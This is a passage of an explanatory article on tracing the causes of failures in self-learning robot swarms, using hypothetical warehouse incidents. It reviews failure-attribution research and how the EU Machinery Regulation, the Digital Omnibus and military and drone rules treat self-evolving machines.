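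Results have improved since. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program on the internal activity of a language model as it reads a log. The program found the faulty step in 45.4% of the failures from automatically generated teams and 33.3% of those from a hand-built team. It reached 91.4% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but it had trained on other examples from that benchmark, where each failure came from a single inserted error. On one part of a third benchmark, it ranked the faulty step first in 36% of cases and in its top five in 78%, so it could be useful for giving a human investigator a shortlist.

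These percentages depend on what counts as the right answer. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they blame the earliest decisive error. In the warehouse, this rule could blame robot 12, which did nothing wrong. They also assume that only one agent acts at a time, whereas swarm robots all act at once. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for any intervention that works, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides 289 cases labelled by experts and allows more than one answer.

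### When there is no single culprit

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for every minimal set of corrections that would have prevented a failure. This separates cases where either of two corrections is enough from cases where both are necessary. In the trolley collision, either good brakes or the old controller would have been enough. Two corrections are necessary when eight robots are in an aisle with room for six, because two of them have to leave.

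Li and colleagues tested their method on simulated teams of four agents. It found all the smallest repairs in all 90 cases within its scope, with about 25 replays per case compared with 56 for an exhaustive search. Replaying with one correction at a time missed every case that needed two. But the method depends on complete records. When the researchers hid 10% of the links between events, it found the full answer in only about 55% of cases. In a swarm, a missing link could be a radio message that nobody logged.

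The method is limited to two corrections at once and leaves out joint failures in which one faulty event influences the other. Controllers that descend from one another could often produce such failures. The number of replays would also be a problem, since an exhaustive search through 200 updates, one or two at a time, would take 20,101 replays.

The jam by the fire door is an even harder case. Suppose each of the 43 updates sent one robot into the side aisle, where the limit is six. If investigators remove any one update and replay the morning, 42 robots still block the aisle, so this test doesn't identify any of the updates as the cause. To prevent the jam, they would have to remove 37 updates, and there are about 6.1 million ways to choose which. Dividing the blame equally among the updates is fair, but it doesn't help investigators decide what to change.

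An audit can still show when the seventh robot entered the aisle, which updates sent robots there, and whether every robot followed its program. It can also show who signed the rule that allowed the changes without anyone counting them together.

Investigators can also replay the morning with different safeguards, such as the six digital passes. Letting no more than 20 robots learn the same lesson in one day would probably not have helped, because the 43 updates arrived over two weeks, at about three a day.

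## What the law requires of machines that change their own behaviour

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require manufacturers to keep some of the records an investigator would need and to limit what a machine may learn. It replaces a directive from 2006 and refers to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts among the regulation's central features.

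Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, who has to assess the risks and show that the machine meets the safety requirements before selling it. A company that builds robots for its own warehouse counts as a manufacturer too.

### Whether a swarm is one machine

The regulation treats several machines as one if they "are arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" to achieve the same end. A bottling line clearly qualifies. The 200 warehouse robots all deliver shelves, so they share an end, but nothing controls them as a whole.

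A lawyer could argue that a swarm is one machine, since one company may have sold all the robots together, with a common radio protocol and stop signal. A lawyer could also argue that the robots are separate machines, because each follows its own program and any of them can leave without affecting how the rest work.

Whether a swarm counts as one machine matters because the risk assessment must cover interactions between machines that together form one. If the swarm is one machine, its manufacturer has to consider whether the robots could together block a fire door. If it is 200 separate machines, the binding text does not clearly require this. The recitals, which explain the regulation but are not binding, are broader. Under them, manufacturers should assess interactions with other machines in a coordinated system, which "can" be a single machine but apparently need not be.

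If the robots came from three companies, someone would also have to assess the combination, probably the warehouse operator, who puts it into service.

The assessment must also cover hazards from changes in the robots' behaviour, but only those that are foreseeable at the time of sale and result from an "intended evolution" of that behaviour. A manufacturer that lets robots learn quicker routes can foresee that many will choose the same one, but could hardly foresee that they would choose a particular side aisle at ten in the morning. The regulation does not specify how detailed the foresight must be. A sensible manufacturer would assess crowding in general and give the operator a way to cap the number of robots in any aisle.

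### Limits on what robots may change

The main rules for control systems are in section 1.2.1 of Annex III. The last two columns of the table are inferences about the warehouse.

| Requirement | Warehouse example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, where this could create a hazard | Robots may learn new routes to the chargers, but not to brake too late | Whether this covers a change that is dangerous only in combination with another robot's change |
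| It may not act beyond its defined task and movement space | A robot that moves shelves may not start clearing fallen boxes | How broadly the manufacturer may define the task |
| Software-based safety systems must record their safety-related decisions, and each record must last a year | The safety filter's decisions to brake | Whether a choice of route can be safety-related |
| A log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale must last five years | Each new version of the safety filter | Whether a robot that retrains its own software has "uploaded" it |
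| It must be possible to correct the machine at all times | Returning a robot to an earlier controller | Whether this includes robots out of radio range, or copies of a bad lesson in other robots |

The first rule would forbid almost all learning if read strictly, because nearly any change could create a hazard in some situation. A looser reading would permit the updates to robots A and B at the crossing, since each was acceptable on its own. The word "could" supports a fairly strict reading here, because the manufacturer knew that both robots were able to learn the same thing. A manufacturer might comply by letting robots learn only within ranges that engineers have tested in combination.

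The second rule would not have prevented the jam by the fire door, because the side aisle was part of the robots' permitted space.

Under the two rules on records, an owner who planned to delete most driving data after a week would have to keep the safety-related part for a year. After robot 41 hit the trolley, an authority could ask for the record of the robot's decision to brake, but these rules would not necessarily preserve the link to robot 12. Section 1.1.9, on protection against tampering, comes closer to preserving it. The section requires a machine to collect evidence of any modification of its installed software, legitimate or not, and to be able to identify at all times the software it needs to operate safely. This presumably includes changes that a robot makes to itself, but the section sets no retention period and does not require a record of where a change originated.

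The regulation also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. Another rule forbids overloading operators with information. With 200 robots, a manufacturer could probably satisfy both rules only by summarising what the swarm is doing.

### Stopping and supervising the robots

Under section 1.2.4.4, the stop controls of machines designed to work together must also be able to stop related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous. The emergency stop on one warehouse robot might therefore have to stop the robots working with it. But section 3.3.3 exempts "the travelling function" from all of section 1.2.4, so the rule seems to cover the robots' lifting forks but not their driving, which is probably the greater danger.

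Under the rules on driving, remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if they receive no valid signal within a set time. An expiring permission to drive would work the same way. It is unclear whether the stopping requirement applies to autonomous robots with a remote supervisor. Autonomous mobile machines must operate in an enclosed, protected zone or be able to detect people and obstacles, and some must do both.

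Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function, and they must not be able to operate while it is inactive. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing. It may let the supervisor stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state, but nothing else. An order such as "stay out of the side aisle" would have to go through another control.

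The supervisory function may permit these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Taken literally, this would prevent the supervisor from stopping the robots remotely after losing sight of them, which is when the OFFSET commander most needed to recall the drones. The legislators presumably wanted to prevent people from starting machines they cannot see. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by making the robots stop automatically when the supervisor can no longer see them.

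These rules concern movement and other hazardous functions. None expressly requires a way to stop robots from learning or sharing what they learn, though the duty to keep a machine correctable might imply such a requirement.

### Planned and unplanned changes

A change after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
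2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

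Planned changes do not trigger a new assessment because the original assessment should already have covered them. A manufacturer could therefore assess a range of settings once and let robots learn within it, but would have to address the hazards of every setting in that range.

Because of the third condition, some dangerous changes do not count as substantial modifications. Robot 41 needed repaired brakes or its old controller, not a new protective device, so its update was probably not a substantial modification, even if nobody had planned it. The update might still be evidence that the robot's design violated the ban on hazardous self-generated changes, in which case the manufacturer would have to correct it. A robot that unexpectedly learned to carry two shelves at once, and then needed a wider base to stay upright, would be a clearer case of substantial modification.

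The law also assumes that a person or company carries out the modification. If a robot modifies itself, the regulation does not settle whether responsibility lies with the manufacturer that designed the learning process or the operator that left it running.

Robots sold under the old directive before 20 January 2027 may stay on the market. A robot sold in December 2026 could presumably keep changing for years without having to meet the new requirements, unless a change was substantial.

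### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", although the term determines who has to check a machine. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The same applies to similar safety systems built into a machine, though the independent check then covers only the system and not the rest of the machine. In the warehouse, a learned detector that makes robots stop for people might need an independent check, while a learned route planner would not.

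Intertek (2025), a testing company that offers compliance services, favours a broad reading of "self-evolving". It includes neural networks trained before sale, even if their parameters never change again, because their behaviour came from learning and can be hard to predict. A narrower reading covers only systems that continue to learn after sale.

The wording supports the narrow reading. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* notes that the regulation treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. The legislators would not have needed both if every trained model were self-evolving.

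The recitals give the broad reading some support. They justify independent checks partly on the grounds that the systems are opaque and depend on data, which is also true of frozen networks. They exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense, so the exemption may not cover it.

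A robot that retrains its people detector every night is self-evolving on both readings. The dispute matters more for a robot with a frozen detector and a route planner that keeps learning, a design engineers might choose so that their safety tests stay valid. On the narrow reading, the frozen detector is not self-evolving, which gives manufacturers a reason to choose this design. On the broad reading, they lose that incentive, but an independent body examines every learned detector. The difference may be smaller for detectors sold as separate protective devices. Even if such a detector is not self-evolving, its manufacturer may assess it without an independent body only if it follows harmonised standards (officially recognised technical standards) that cover all the relevant requirements.

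The European Commission's official guide could reduce the uncertainty, but the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that it will not be binding. The expert group endorsed four of its chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on tampering and the five-year software log, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. When IBF last updated its page on 11 November, ten weeks before the regulation was due to take effect, the drafters had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions and were still finishing the explanations of autonomous mobile machines.

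Standards leave a similar gap. At the April meeting, participants worried that existing standards cover the new AI requirements only in part. Robot standards still concentrate on single robots and installations. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, has one part on robots and another on robot applications and cells, but neither sets limits for the emergent behaviour of a swarm.

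### The Digital Omnibus

Until July 2026, AI safety components in machinery were due to come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

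Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. Where no such standards are available yet, Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to limit their liability by assessing risks against current technical standards and taking account of the state of science.

The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for about 18 months without the added AI requirements. The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These articles are especially important for robots that change after sale, because an assessment at the time of sale can cover only foreseen changes.

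The Omnibus also clarifies what the AI Act means by a safety component, and the Commission's new requirements will depend on this definition. Software intended only to improve performance does not have a safety function, but it can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The warehouse route planners might not qualify on either ground, because their purpose is to save time and none of them had failed when they filled the aisle by the fire door.

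Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers from following two sets of rules. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called the existing rules too tight for industrial AI. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption for machinery but wanted similar relief for medical devices. Another industry group, CCIA, complained that the package as a whole simplified too little.

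BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, objected that the package took critical AI systems out of the rules and that later Commission acts could weaken existing safeguards. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by the German occupational safety body KAN, says the machinery amendment was proposed at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

The law limits the danger BEUC sees, because the Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. But legislators left the Commission to turn general rules for AI systems into requirements for machines. For self-evolving robots, much will depend on whether those requirements treat each nightly update as part of the approved design or as a new version that needs checking.

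### Military machines and aircraft

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, machines specially designed for military or police use, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes aircraft used for transport, and other aeronautical products to the extent that EU aviation law covers the same safety requirements. Many of the swarms researchers have tested would therefore fall outside it.

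In the United States, the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the weapon must be tested again, so a swarm that retrained every night would need almost constant testing.

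Countries have also discussed international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's 2026 review conference, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block a text.

The US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, let a pilot fly only one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Drone light shows depend on such waivers. The agency grants each waiver for the operation the applicant described, so an operator whose drones began to rewrite their own flight software would presumably have to apply again.
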